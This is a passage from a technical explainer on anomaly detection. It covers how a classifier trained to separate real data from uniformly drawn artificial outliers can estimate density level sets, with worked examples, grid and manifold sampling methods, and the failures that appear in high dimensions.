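# Rejecting low-density inputs with a classifier trained against artificial outliers

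## What it means to reject low-density inputs

Low-density rejection is a way to decide which inputs a system should refuse when its designer has only examples of normal inputs. The designer works out where normal inputs are common and where they are rare, and has the system refuse any input that falls where they are rare. Statisticians and computer scientists study the problem under several names, including anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and one-class (or single-class) classification. One indirect solution is to make up a set of false inputs, train a classifier to tell the real inputs from the false ones, and refuse any new input to which the classifier gives too low a score.

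The second class usually has no examples because they are impractical or impossible to collect in advance. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, give the case of an engineer who wants to predict a machine's failure but would have to break the machine to record data from it in that state. A login monitor that recognises people by how they type can gather any amount of the owner's typing, but none from a future intruder. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that a handful of labelled anomalies rarely represents the rest, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to language models in *Trust The Typical*. Their filter, built from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, flags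 prompts that lie unusually far from the safe ones.

### Density, support and the smallest region

Normal inputs come from an unknown distribution P, called the target distribution. Its density, p, measures how concentrated P is at each point, in probability per unit of length, area or volume. A small region around a point x therefore has a probability of roughly p(x) times the region's size.

Suppose a sensor reads a machine's temperature on a scale where normal readings average 0 and follow the standard bell curve. The density is about 0.40 at 0, 0.058 at 1.96 and 0.004 at 3. The support is the region where the target distribution can produce points. Here it is the whole line, because the curve never reaches zero. A level set contains all points whose density exceeds a chosen value. For the value 0.058, it is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. A minimum-volume set is the smallest region that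 holds a chosen share of the target distribution. For a share of 95%, it is that same interval, which is 3.92 units long. Other regions also hold 95% but are larger. The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 is 4.08 units long, and the region above −1.64 is infinitely long.

The level set and the minimum-volume set agree because both consist of the densest points. To cover 95% of the probability in the shortest length, we take the densest points first, since they add the most probability per unit of length, and stop at 95%. This gives all the points above some density, which is a level set. The two sets can differ only when the density is flat at the stopping height. For example, if normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, any part of that range with total length 0.95 is a minimum-volume set for 95%, but a level set is either the whole range or empty.

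An input can be close to the average and still have low density. If the machine idles at about 30 degrees and runs under load at about 70, a reading of 50 may be the exact mean of all normal readings even though the machine hardly ever produces it. The 95% level set then has two pieces with a gap between them, and 50 falls in the gap.

"Smallest" also depends on how size is measured. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, define the density relative to a reference distribution that the designer chooses. The reference and the threshold together determine which points count as anomalous. Measuring size by ordinary length or volume corresponds to a uniform reference, which many popular methods implicitly assume. With a uniform reference, recording the logarithm of the temperature instead of the temperature itself changes the density, and can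 change which readings count as rare.

### What a tolerance of 5% commits the designer to

A rule's rejection region is the set of inputs it rejects. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, judge this region by two error rates. The learner has a sample from P and a tolerance δ, the largest share of normal inputs that the user is willing to reject. A new input comes from either P or another distribution Q, which the learner has never seen and an adversary may have chosen. The false-positive rate is the share of inputs from P that the rule rejects, and the miss rate is the share of inputs from Q that it accepts. A rule is valid if its false-positive rate is at most δ, and the best valid rule has the lowest guaranteed miss rate.

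With δ at 5%, the rule may reject one normal input in twenty, and a low-density rule uses that whole allowance. A login monitor that handles 10,000 genuine logins a day would turn away about 500 of them. The rule rejects everything outside the support, which causes no false positives because normal inputs never land there. It also rejects the lowest-density part of the support, which accounts for all the false positives. The rule therefore estimates a level set rather than the support. El-Yaniv and Nisenson put both in one family, the smallest sets with probability above β, where setting β to 0 gives the support and setting it to 1 − δ gives low-density rejection. The difference is large for the bell-curve sensor, where a perfect estimate of the support would accept every reading, including one of 40.

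Using the false-positive tolerance to reject the lowest-density region relies on an assumption about Q. Steinwart and colleagues state it as the idea that anomalies are not concentrated, and Davenport and colleagues describe the uniform distribution as a noninformative prior on anomalies. If foreign readings fall evenly between −10 and 10, the miss rate is the accepted length divided by 20. The interval from −1.96 to 1.96 lets in 19.6% of them, the lopsided interval from −1.75 to 2.33 lets in 20.4%, and the rule that accepts everything above −1.64 lets in 58%. All three rules have a false-positive rate of 5%, so a designer who checks only that rate cannot tell them apart.

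The normal data are enough to estimate the false-positive rate and, with more effort, the level set. The designer cannot estimate the miss rate from them without assuming something about Q. A rule can therefore reject exactly the intended share of normal inputs while estimating the level set poorly. Even a rule that matches the level set exactly can accept most of the inputs it was meant to reject.

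### Impossible, rare and foreign inputs

Writers on the subject often conflate inputs outside the support, inputs in low-density regions, and inputs from another source. Suppose a monitor checks a car's fuel gauge, which reads from 0 to 100, and the owner usually keeps the tank between 30 and 90. A reading of 140 is outside the support. A reading of 2 is inside the support but has low density, because the owner rarely lets the tank get that low. If someone connects the monitor to a different car whose tank is at 60, that reading is out-of-distribution in the strict sense because it comes from another source, even though it lies where the owner's own readings are densest.

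Ruff and colleagues draw a similar distinction with cats. If the target distribution is cats, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same. The methods do look for low density in each case, but that doesn't mean they work equally well in each. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) stress this difference in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that deciding whether x is foreign requires comparing its probability under the foreign source with its probability under the normal one, and p(x) gives only the second.

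In a one-dimensional example, normal readings follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign readings follow an equally wide bell curve around 2. The 5% rule, which accepts readings from −1.96 to 1.96, lets in 48% of the foreign readings. It also rejects a reading of −2.5, which is about 1,100 times as probable under the normal source as under the foreign one, and accepts a reading of 1.5, which is 2.7 times as probable under the foreign source. The rule identifies the low-density region exactly, with no estimation error, but nearly half of the foreign readings fall outside that region.

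How much this matters in practice depends on where foreign inputs come from. Ganguly and colleagues hold that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, since they must depart from natural language to work. On OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive language, one version of their filter flagged 2.0% of safe texts while catching 95% of offensive ones, compared with 75.2% of safe texts flagged by the best competing system. But OffensEval consists of tweets and the safe corpus consists of instructions to chat assistants, so some of the separation may reflect genre rather than offensiveness. Adversarial prompts also need not be out-of-distribution, because an intruder who has watched legitimate users can imitate their most common behaviour, as El-Yaniv and Nisenson observe.

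### Direct ways to find the region

One of the simpler direct methods comes from Devroye and Wise (1980), who put a ball of fixed radius around every training point and took the union of the balls as an estimate of the support. The radius has to shrink as data accumulate, but if it shrinks too fast, gaps open between neighbouring points. *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021) states that the estimate converges in probability if the radius shrinks to zero more slowly than n^(−1/d), for n points in d dimensions. For 10,000 points, n^(−1/d) is 0.01 in two dimensions and 0.40 in ten, so in ten dimensions the balls stay large until n is very large. Because the method estimates the support, it has no natural place for a tolerance.

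To build a kernel density estimate, the designer places a small smooth bump on each training point and adds the bumps up to estimate the density p. The detector rejects inputs where the estimate falls below a threshold, chosen so that about 5% of the normal points lie under it. Davenport and colleagues write that density estimation typically performs very poorly on real problems. Ruff and colleagues explain that it needs so much data because it estimates every level set of the density at once, when the user wants only one. El-Yaniv and Nisenson note, however, that statisticians have analysed the thresholded estimate thoroughly, while researchers on one-class problems have tended to pass it over for heuristics with no proof of convergence.

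The best-known alternative is the one-class support vector machine. In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) sought a simple region that a new normal point would fall outside with a probability fixed in advance. Their method maps the training points into a high-dimensional space and looks for a flat boundary that separates most of them from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. This gives good control over the share of normal points rejected, but El-Yaniv and Nisenson stress that it doesn't guarantee that the region converges to the smallest one. Davenport and colleagues found this to be a practical problem too, because many settings of the machine's parameters enclose the required 95%. To pick the setting with the smallest volume, they had to scatter a large number of uniform random points and count how many fell inside, and those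 points could just as well have been used for training.

### The classifier method in four steps

The classifier method rejects low-density inputs by training a classifier to separate real data from artificial outliers. *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* (2026) sorts one-class methods into five categories by how they compute a score, and one category is "fake-based methods". Training against artificial outliers was already a well-known heuristic when Steinwart and colleagues showed that it has a sound justification, provided that the designer samples the artificial points suitably and matches the classifier to them.

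1. The designer generates artificial outliers by drawing points from a known reference distribution, often one that is uniform over some region around the data.
2. The designer labels the real points +1 and the artificial ones −1, and trains a soft classifier on the two classes. A soft classifier outputs a number, the score, which is higher the more a point looks like a real one.
3. The designer computes the scores of real points and sets the threshold at their δ-quantile. With 1,000 real points and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold lies at about the fiftieth-lowest score.
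4. The system scores each new input and rejects it if the score falls below the threshold. El-Yaniv and Nisenson also reject outright any input outside the region that the artificial outliers came from, where the classifier has had nothing to learn from.

For the machine that idles at 30 degrees and runs at 70, the designer might draw 1,000 artificial readings evenly between 0 and 100. Real readings outnumber the artificial ones near 30 and 70 but are outnumbered near 50. A classifier that learns these proportions gives 50 a low score, even though the designer never specified the gap. Since artificial readings are equally common everywhere, the proportion of real ones rises and falls with p, so the scores can stand in for the density.

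The classifier has to be soft, giving a score instead of a yes or no, because a yes-or-no classifier's false-positive rate depends on the range of the artificial points. With equal numbers of real and artificial points, an ideal yes-or-no classifier accepts an input wherever real points are more common. For the bell-curve sensor, that rule rejects 9.6% of normal readings if the artificial ones range from −5 to 5, and 0.7% if they range from −50 to 50. With scores, the designer can keep either range and move the threshold until the rule rejects 5% of normal readings.

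## Why the classifier's score ranks points by density

The classifier's score estimates the probability that a point at x is real rather than an artificial outlier. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on x only through the ratio p(x)/u(x), where p is the unknown density of the real points and u is the density of the reference distribution the designer chose for the outliers. If u is constant, ranking points by this probability also ranks them by p.

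### The formula

Take a mixture of N points in which a share s are real. A small region of size Δ around x should contain about N·s·p(x)·Δ real points and N·(1−s)·u(x)·Δ artificial ones. Dividing the number of real points by the total cancels N and Δ, which leaves

probability that x is real = s·p(x) / (s·p(x) + (1−s)·u(x)).

Steinwart and colleagues prove this for any target distribution that has a density relative to the reference distribution. The odds, meaning the probability that x is real divided by the probability that it is artificial, have a simpler form:

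odds that x is real = s/(1−s) × p(x)/u(x).

The first factor is the same for every x, so adding artificial points lowers every score without changing their order. With a uniform reference, the odds are proportional to p(x), so a point with twice the density has twice the odds of being real.

A trained classifier only approximates this probability. El-Yaniv and Nisenson's algorithm relies on a consistent soft classifier, which approaches the best possible classifier as data accumulate. Its scores rise strictly with p throughout the support if the training loss meets certain conditions and the reference is uniform. The scores need not be probabilities, because the rejection rule uses only their order. Using the log odds would reject the same inputs, as would using an algorithm that ranks points without scoring them.

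The artificial outliers do not have to look like real anomalies. In *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024) apply the same formula to neural networks and generate artificial points only as a contrast that helps the network learn the boundary of normal data. Many of these points will land among the real ones. The method needs this overlap, although Theiler and Cai (2003) concede in *Resampling Approach for Anomaly Detection in Multispectral Images* that it can seem unintuitive, since anomalies should differ from normal data. If no artificial points could fall near x, u(x) would be zero and the score would be 1 whether p(x) was large or small.

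### A worked example

Let normal inputs fall between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x, so they are rare near 0 and most common near 1. The designer draws as many artificial outliers as there are real points, uniformly from the same interval, so u(x) = 1. The ideal score is then 2x/(2x+1), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2/3 at x = 1. Even a point at x = 1 therefore has a one-in-three chance of being artificial.

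The share of normal inputs below x is x². With a tolerance of 5%, the designer sets x² = 0.05, which gives x = 0.224, where the score is 0.309. The rule rejects any input that scores below 0.309, which means exactly the inputs below x = 0.224. Cutting at a score of 0.5 instead, as a yes-or-no classifier does, would reject every input below x = 0.5, including 25% of normal inputs.

With four artificial points for every real one, s falls to 0.2 and the score becomes 2x/(2x+4). The 5% cutoff drops to 0.101 but still corresponds to x = 0.224, so the rejection region is the same. A cutoff of 0.5 would now reject every normal input, because no score exceeds 1/3. Hempstalk, Frank and Witten (2008), in *One-Class Classification by Combining Density and Class Probability Estimation*, warn that a learner that minimises its number of errors will classify everything as artificial once artificial points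 are numerous enough. They avoid this by having the learner estimate probabilities.

| Artificial points per real point | Score cutoff for a 5% tolerance | Normal inputs rejected by a cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.641 | 1.6% |
| 0.447 | 0.500 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.309 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.101 | 100% |

These figures assume a perfect classifier. With finite data, the number of artificial points also affects how accurately the classifier learns the score. Zhou and colleagues mention an earlier neural-network detector whose designer used 30 to 60 artificial points per normal one, a range based on limited trials. At 30 to one, the cutoff in this example would be about 0.015, so the classifier would have to distinguish between very small probabilities.

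### Level sets as a classification problem

At a ratio of 0.447 artificial points per real one, a cut at 0.5 rejects exactly 5% of normal inputs. This ratio is also the density at the edge of the rejection region, since p(0.224) = 0.447. Steinwart and colleagues prove that the ratio of artificial to real points always equals the density at the edge, measured relative to the reference. Let ρ be the relative density below which the designer wants to reject inputs. If the share of real points is s = 1/(1+ρ), there are ρ artificial points per real one, and the odds that x is real equal p(x)/u(x) divided by ρ. These odds exceed 1 exactly where p(x)/u(x) exceeds ρ, so the best yes-or-no classifier for that mixture accepts the inputs whose density ratio is above ρ, apart from a set of size zero.

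A designer who knows ρ could use an ordinary yes-or-no classifier with this mixture. The counts need not match, because training can weight errors on real points by 1/(1+ρ) and errors on artificial points by ρ/(1+ρ). But a designer who starts from a tolerance, such as rejecting 5% of normal inputs, does not know ρ, because the level that meets the tolerance depends on the unknown p. That designer still needs a soft classifier.

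### Measuring a rule without knowing the true region

The link to classification also gives designers a way to compare rules. The standard measure of error in this field is the size of the set where a rule's accepted region and the true level set differ. If a rule in the example accepts inputs above 0.324 instead of 0.224, this region error is 0.1. Calculating it requires the true level set, which the designer is trying to find. Steinwart and colleagues know of no method for estimating the region error from test data with guaranteed accuracy, and they strongly believe that none can exist.

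They use the classification risk instead, which is the weighted rate of mistakes in telling real points from artificial ones:

risk = (share of real points rejected + ρ × share of artificial points accepted) / (1+ρ).

The designer can estimate the false-positive rate, which is the share of real points rejected, by counting rejections among real points held out of training. The designer can also estimate the share of artificial points accepted by generating as many new ones as needed and counting acceptances. With a uniform reference, this second share is the accepted region's fraction of the total volume.

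We can compare three rules for the example by their risk at ρ = 0.447, without knowing p. The correct rule, which rejects inputs below 0.224, rejects 5% of real points and accepts 77.6% of artificial ones, for a risk of 0.274. A rule that rejects inputs above 0.975 also rejects 5% of real points, but it accepts 97.5% of artificial ones and has a risk of 0.336. Accepting everything has a risk of 0.309. The first two rules therefore have clearly different risks despite their equal false-positive rates, and the second is worse than having no filter.

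Steinwart and colleagues show that the region error of a sequence of rules goes to zero if and only if their risk goes to the lowest achievable value. In the proof, putting a point x on the wrong side of the boundary adds to the risk in proportion to the gap between the odds-based probability at x and one half. That gap is zero only where the density ratio equals ρ, and the theorem assumes that such points occupy no volume. Every misplaced region of positive size therefore adds to the risk, so the excess risk cannot go to zero while such a region remains.

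However, a misplaced boundary can add very little risk. In the example, moving the boundary from 0.224 to 0.324 puts a tenth of the interval on the wrong side but raises the risk only from 0.274 to 0.281. The increase in this example is the square of the boundary's displacement divided by 1.447, so a displacement of 0.01 adds less than 0.0001. How quickly the region error shrinks as the risk falls depends on how steeply the density crosses the level ρ.

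This limits what a small validation set can show. In two experiments, Steinwart and colleagues chose their classifiers' settings using 500 held-out real points and 2,000 artificial ones. With samples of that size, the measured difference in risk between the boundaries at 0.224 and 0.324 would have a standard error of about 0.007, as large as the difference. The designer could easily choose the wrong boundary. More artificial points would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real ones. The designer also doesn't know the lowest achievable risk, so the measure can be used to rank two rules but not to tell how far the better one is from the true level set.

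Researchers had searched for level sets since the 1980s by maximising excess mass. A region's excess mass is its probability under the target distribution minus ρ times its size under the reference. Steinwart and colleagues show that this equals 1 − (1+ρ) × risk, so the region with the greatest excess mass is the one with the least risk. According to them, nobody had noticed that maximising excess mass minimised a classification error, or had used excess mass to score competing methods.

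### The reference distribution defines the anomaly

With a reference that is not uniform, the score ranks points by p(x)/u(x), which can give a very different order from ranking by density. Suppose the artificial outliers have density u(x) = 3x², which concentrates them near 1 even more than the real points. The ratio p(x)/u(x) is then 2/(3x), which falls as x rises, so the 5% rule rejects inputs above 0.975, where normal inputs are most common. This rule is optimal for outliers drawn from u(x), although it was worse than rejecting inputs at random when the outliers were uniform.

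This is why Steinwart and colleagues treat the reference as part of the definition of an anomaly. Being able to choose the reference freely matters particularly for categorical data, such as the type of a network connection, where length and volume have no obvious meaning.

Theiler and Cai demonstrated the effect on a 200-by-200-pixel satellite image of Los Alamos, New Mexico, with four colour channels. They first trained a classifier to distinguish the image's pixels from artificial ones spread uniformly over the possible channel values. The pixels it marked as anomalous were mostly very bright or very dark, such as rooftops and the shadows of trees. They then built new artificial pixels by taking the value in each channel from a different, randomly chosen real pixel. These had the same range of brightness in each channel as the image but no correlation between channels. The classifier now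 marked pixels for unusual colour rather than unusual brightness, and the main anomaly was a yellow-green glow behind a truck on a road.

The density ratio explains the change. Because the channels in the image rise and fall together, a pixel bright in all four is rare in the image but even rarer among the scrambled pixels, so its ratio is high. A pixel bright in one channel and dark in a closely related one has a low ratio because it is more common among the scrambled pixels than in the image. Theiler and Cai wanted this control because an image analyst may already know that some kinds of anomaly are uninteresting, such as plain brightness.

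Real anomalies can also serve as the reference, but the detector may then accept a rare input because known anomalies are even rarer there. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a detector trained on the blood pressure of healthy patients and of patients whose illness raises it. A new patient arrives with very low blood pressure. Few healthy patients have such a reading, but almost none of the known sick patients do, so the ratio of healthy to sick density is high and the detector accepts the patient as normal. They propose mixing uniform artificial points into the anomalous class. If the healthy density at that reading is 0.01 and the sick density is 0.0001, both relative to a uniform reference, the ratio is 100. Making half of the anomalous class uniform lowers the ratio to about 0.02, so the detector can reject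 the patient.

Whether a reference can be wrong depends on what the user wants from the detector. Steinwart and colleagues distinguish two kinds of user. The first chooses the reference and level to define what counts as anomalous, so the choice introduces no error. The second wants to find something that exists independently of that choice, such as network intrusions, and has to guess where intrusions fall relative to normal traffic. A detector based on a bad guess can have nearly the lowest possible risk and still miss most intrusions. Steinwart and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of grading anomaly detectors on labelled attack data, because a poor grade may reflect a bad guess about the attacks rather than a badly estimated level set.

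### Earlier uses of artificial outliers

Fan, Miller and colleagues (2001), in *Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions*, wanted a rule-learning program to recognise attacks absent from its training data. They made "near misses" by taking a real network connection and changing the value of one feature. They generated more of these for feature values that were rare in the data, to stop the program from learning overly general rules that covered small groups of normal connections along with large ones. Trained on only normal connections and near misses, the program flagged 94% of intrusions overall but only 1.3% of probing attacks, in which an intruder scans a network for weaknesses.

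Fan and colleagues assumed that near misses were truly anomalous and proposed filtering out any that a first model classified as normal. The density formula suggests caution, because removing artificial points from the region where real points lie pushes u towards zero there and the score towards 1, so the classifier loses the information it needs to rank common inputs above rare ones. With perfect filtering, the classifier would learn only the edge of the support. Changing features also produces a complicated reference density, which Fan and colleagues did not calculate, so it is hard to say which level set their program was approximating.

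Two years later, Theiler and Cai came closer to the eventual theory by observing that, with a uniform reference, the ideal boundary is a contour of p. Training a classifier against uniform artificial points therefore directly targets the smallest region that holds a given share of normal data. They took the technique from a textbook by Hastie and colleagues, who had described it for a different purpose and called it part of "statistics folklore". Steinwart, Hush and Scovel credit a talk by Theiler with inspiring their work. They announced the result in *Density Level Detection is Classification* (2004) and published the full framework a year later. Their theory justifies the heuristic only when the designer draws the artificial points from the chosen reference and weights the two classes to match ρ, and they caution that other sampling schemes can perform badly.

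### Turning the score back into a density

Hempstalk and colleagues use the formula in the opposite direction, to calculate p from the score. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = (1−s)/s × score(x)/(1−score(x)) × u(x).

In the worked example with equal classes, the input x = 0.224 has a score of 0.309. Its odds are 0.309/0.691 = 0.447, which is the correct density. With four artificial points per real one, the score is 0.101 and the odds are 0.112. Multiplying these odds by (1−s)/s = 4 gives 0.447 again.

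Inverting the score to recover the density lets the designer use a non-uniform reference without changing which inputs count as rare. When the artificial outliers came from u(x) = 3x², the raw score ranked the points in reverse order of density. Multiplying the odds, 2/(3x), by 3x² gives 2x, which restores the original order. With a non-uniform reference, the designer can therefore threshold either the score, to reject inputs that are rare relative to the reference, or the recovered density, to reject inputs that are rare per unit of volume.

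Hempstalk and colleagues needed this freedom because they were trying to recognise typists from many measurements. As the number of measurements grows, uniform artificial points almost never land near the real ones, so the classifier has too little to compare them with. They consider a uniform reference worthwhile only for problems with very few dimensions. They first fit a simple density to the real points, such as a bell curve for each measurement. They then draw artificial points from that density, train a set of decision trees to estimate the probability that a point is real, and put that probability into the formula with the simple density as u.

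The classifier's odds thus correct the first estimate, lowering it where the simple density is too high and artificial points outnumber real ones, and raising it where the simple density is too low. If the simple density were perfect, the score would equal s everywhere and the formula would return u unchanged. The corrected function may not integrate to 1, as a true density must, but this does not matter for rejection because the designer sets the threshold from the ranking. The factor (1−s)/s can be dropped for the same reason.

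The correction is least reliable where the first estimate is far too low. Real points far outnumber artificial ones there, so the scores are close to 1, where small errors have large effects. An error that raises the score from 0.99 to 0.995 raises the odds from 99 to 199, which roughly doubles the estimated density. A first estimate that puts some artificial points wherever real ones occur avoids the largest of these errors.

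Friedland, Gentzel and Jensen later explored a family of estimates built the same way, from a probabilistic classifier and a naive density, in *Classifier-Adjusted Density Estimation for Anomaly Detection and One-Class Classification* (2014). They questioned the common belief that density estimation is unworkable for anomaly detection in many dimensions. El-Yaniv and Nisenson found the technique interesting but noted that it still lacked a proof that the estimate converges to the true density.

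## Where to place the artificial outliers: boxes, neighbourhoods and grids

With a uniform reference, the score ranks inputs by density, but the designer must still choose which region the reference covers. The simplest choice is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest value of each measurement. With many measurements, however, almost none of the artificial outliers in the box land near the training points, which is the problem Hempstalk and colleagues wanted to avoid. Designers have therefore looked for ways to put artificial outliers near the training points while still spreading them evenly.

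### Why a bounding box fails

Suppose normal inputs fill a ball that just touches every side of the box. In two dimensions the ball takes up 79% of the box, so about 7,900 of 10,000 artificial outliers land inside it. In ten dimensions it takes up 0.25%, and about 25 land inside. In twenty dimensions, most of the box's volume is in its corners and the ball's share is about one in 40 million, so 10,000 artificial outliers will almost certainly all miss it.

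The ideal score still ranks the real points by density, but a classifier can no longer learn it. In the twenty-dimensional ball, the real points are on average 40 million times as dense as the artificial ones, so the ideal score is almost exactly 1 throughout most of the ball. The classifier would have to learn tiny differences between these scores with no artificial outliers nearby. Almost any surface in the empty space between the two classes also separates them perfectly, so a loose boundary can have the same training error as a tight one.

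*Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* (Tax and Duin, 2001) describes a milder case, in which the data fill a cube and the outliers come from a cube with edges 10% longer. The larger cube has 2.6 times the volume in ten dimensions and 6.7 times (1.1^20) in twenty. The paper gives a ratio of more than 3,000 for twenty dimensions, but the ratio doesn't reach that until about 84. Tax and Duin are right that the two volumes diverge as the dimension grows.

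Tax and Duin avoid the corners of a box by drawing the artificial outliers from the smallest sphere around the data. They used these outliers to estimate how much volume a one-class classifier accepts. For images of handwritten threes, they needed 100,000 outliers for a reasonably confident estimate, even after reducing the images from 1,024 measurements to about 30. A sphere can also have more volume than a box around the same data. If the data stretch along the diagonal of a ten-dimensional cube, the smallest sphere around them has about 249 times the cube's volume.

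### Thinning and sampling in balls

Davenport and colleagues propose two remedies, thinning and manifold sampling. Independent random points form clumps and leave gaps, and thinning removes the clumps. To get 1,000 artificial outliers, the designer might draw 10,000 and measure the about 50 million distances between pairs. The designer then finds the closest pair, deletes whichever of the two is closer to another remaining point, and repeats until 1,000 are left. These points are evenly spread but still cover the whole box, so thinning alone does not help when normal inputs occupy a tiny part of it.

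Manifold sampling puts the artificial outliers near the data. A manifold is a curve or surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. Data with many related measurements often lie close to one. The designer calculates the average distance from a training point to its tenth-nearest neighbour and uses it as the radius of a ball around every training point. The designer then makes each artificial outlier by picking a training point at random and drawing a point from its ball. Together the balls form a thickened version of the manifold, which can have far less volume than the box. Finally, the designer thins out the sampled points.

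Thinning matters more here than in a box. Without it, artificial outliers are most common where the most balls overlap, which is where training points are densest. The reference density u is then a smoothed copy of p, and the ratio p/u is nearly constant. In the earlier example, where p(x) = 2x between 0 and 1, averaging 2x over an interval centred on x gives 2x again. With classes of equal size, the ideal score would be one half everywhere except near the two ends, and the classifier could not find the 5% cutoff at 0.224. Thinning deletes the most points where they are most crowded, which brings u closer to uniform.

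### The grid method

El-Yaniv and Nisenson get a uniform reference near the data without measuring distances. Their method takes n training points with d measurements each and has three steps.

1. The designer lays a grid over the space, with cells of side g = n^(−1/(d+2)) and an arbitrary origin. To find the cell that contains a point, the designer subtracts the origin, divides by g and rounds each coordinate down.
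2. The designer marks every occupied cell, meaning every cell that contains at least one training point.
3. For each artificial outlier, the designer picks an occupied cell at random and draws a point uniformly inside it. The designer repeats this n times, to get as many artificial outliers as real points.

Step 3 is equally likely to choose any occupied cell, whether it contains one training point or a thousand. Because the cells have equal volume and do not overlap, the artificial outliers are exactly uniform over the occupied cells.

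For example, suppose there are 10,000 training points with two measurements, both between 0 and 1. The cell side is 0.1, so the square has 100 cells. If the points lie in a diagonal band that touches 28 cells, each of those cells receives about 357 artificial outliers. The average score is about 0.58 in a cell with 500 real points and about 0.014 in a cell with 5. With a box, 7,200 of the 10,000 artificial outliers would have gone to empty cells.

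The computer stores only the occupied cells, of which there are at most n, however large the grid is. The method therefore also works for data with no natural limits, where a uniform distribution over the whole space does not exist.

The formula for g sets how fast the cells shrink as data accumulate, but not the units of g. El-Yaniv and Nisenson's theory requires only that g go to zero while n·g^d, the number of training points in a cell of average density, goes to infinity. Any constant multiple of g also meets both conditions, so a designer who records one measurement in metres and another in millimetres will get very different grids unless they rescale the data first.

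### Rejecting inputs in empty cells

El-Yaniv and Nisenson's rule rejects any input in an empty cell without using the classifier, whose score there would depend on how it extrapolates. In the example with p(x) = 2x, a classifier could learn a score that rises with x. If the score keeps rising beyond 1, an input of 40 gets a higher score than any normal input.

Tax and Duin noticed the same danger. They advise anyone who trains an ordinary classifier on artificial outliers to choose one that draws a closed boundary around the data, so that it rejects remote points. El-Yaniv and Nisenson do not need this restriction, because their rule does not use the classifier's output in regions where the classifier had no training data.

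But the rule also rejects normal inputs that fall in empty cells, whatever the threshold. The probability that a new normal input does so is the missing mass. The training scores don't reflect it, because every training point is in an occupied cell. If the missing mass is 3% and the threshold rejects another 5% of normal inputs, the false-positive rate is 8%. El-Yaniv and Nisenson therefore tell designers to keep the combined rate within the tolerated false-positive rate.

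### The grid in many dimensions

The table is for 10,000 training points spread evenly over a unit cube, with a corner of the grid lined up with a corner of the cube. The last column gives the expected missing mass.

| Measurements (d) | Cell side | Training points in a full cell | Cells that meet the cube | New normal inputs in empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 100 | 100 | almost none |
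| 10 | 0.46 | 4.6 | 59,049 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.4 | about 10^15 | 99.9% |

The last column uses an exact formula for the expected missing mass, which Mourtada (2025) proves for any finite set of categories in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*. The formula sums q(1−q)^n over all cells, where q is the probability that a new input lands in the cell and (1−q)^n is the probability that none of the n training points did.

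With 50 measurements, the figure of 1.4 training points in a full-sized cell is misleading. A side of 0.84 fits only once along each edge of the cube, so only one cell lies wholly inside the cube, and it contains 0.014% of the cube's volume. The cube's faces cut through all the other cells. There are about 10^15 cells for 10,000 training points, so a new normal input almost always lands in an empty one. The rule therefore rejects 99.9% of normal inputs before they reach the classifier.

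Real data rarely fill a cube evenly. Suppose instead that the real points, each with 50 measurements, lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet. The sheet may pass through only a few cells of side 0.84, so the missing mass is close to zero. But the artificial outliers are spread across those cells in all 50 dimensions. The chance that one of them lies within 0.1 of the sheet in each of the other 48 directions is about one in 10^30. The grid has the same problem as the bounding box, because no artificial outliers land near the real points.

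### Large cells and small cells

If the grid's cells are too wide, some artificial outliers fall outside the support, but if they are too narrow, some normal inputs fall in empty cells. Suppose normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With cells 0.3 wide, starting at 0, the last occupied cell runs from 0.9 to 1.2, so a sixth of the artificial outliers fall above 1, where there are no normal readings. With cells 0.001 wide, none do, but 1,000 training points would leave about 37% of the 1,000 cells empty, and the rule would reject about 37% of normal readings.

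Covering too much does less harm than covering too little. An artificial outlier outside the support is wasted, and the classifier has to learn to give that area a low score. But a normal input that falls in an empty cell is a false positive that neither the classifier nor the threshold can correct.

A low-density rule would produce some of these false positives anyway. A cell that contains five training points on average is empty less than 1% of the time, while a cell that averages one is empty 37% of the time. When density varies a lot, the empty cells are therefore mostly in sparse areas, which a low-density rule should reject first. When density is nearly flat, as in the cube, they are scattered at random, and rejecting them means rejecting ordinary inputs.

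El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that both problems disappear as n grows. They show in Lemma 32 that the share of artificial outliers outside the support goes to zero. The proof uses Devroye and Wise's result that the union of small regions around the training points converges to the support, together with the fact that each occupied cell lies inside such a region. If the density is positive everywhere, as in a mixture of bell curves, no artificial outlier can fall outside the support at any sample size.

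According to Lemma 38, the missing mass goes to zero. The proof compares p with a histogram on the same grid. The histogram is zero in every empty cell, so the missing mass is part of the histogram's total error, which is known to vanish. The lemma bounds the probability that the missing mass exceeds ε by 2·exp(−2nε² − n·o(1)), where o(1) is an unspecified term that goes to zero as n grows.

That quantity can be decisive at realistic sample sizes. Without it, the bound for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05 would be about 4 × 10^(−22), making a missing mass above 5% practically impossible, yet the expected missing mass in the ten-dimensional cube is 33%. Lemma 38 gives an asymptotic guarantee, but a designer with 10,000 points needs a bound that can be calculated from the data.

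### Estimating the missing mass

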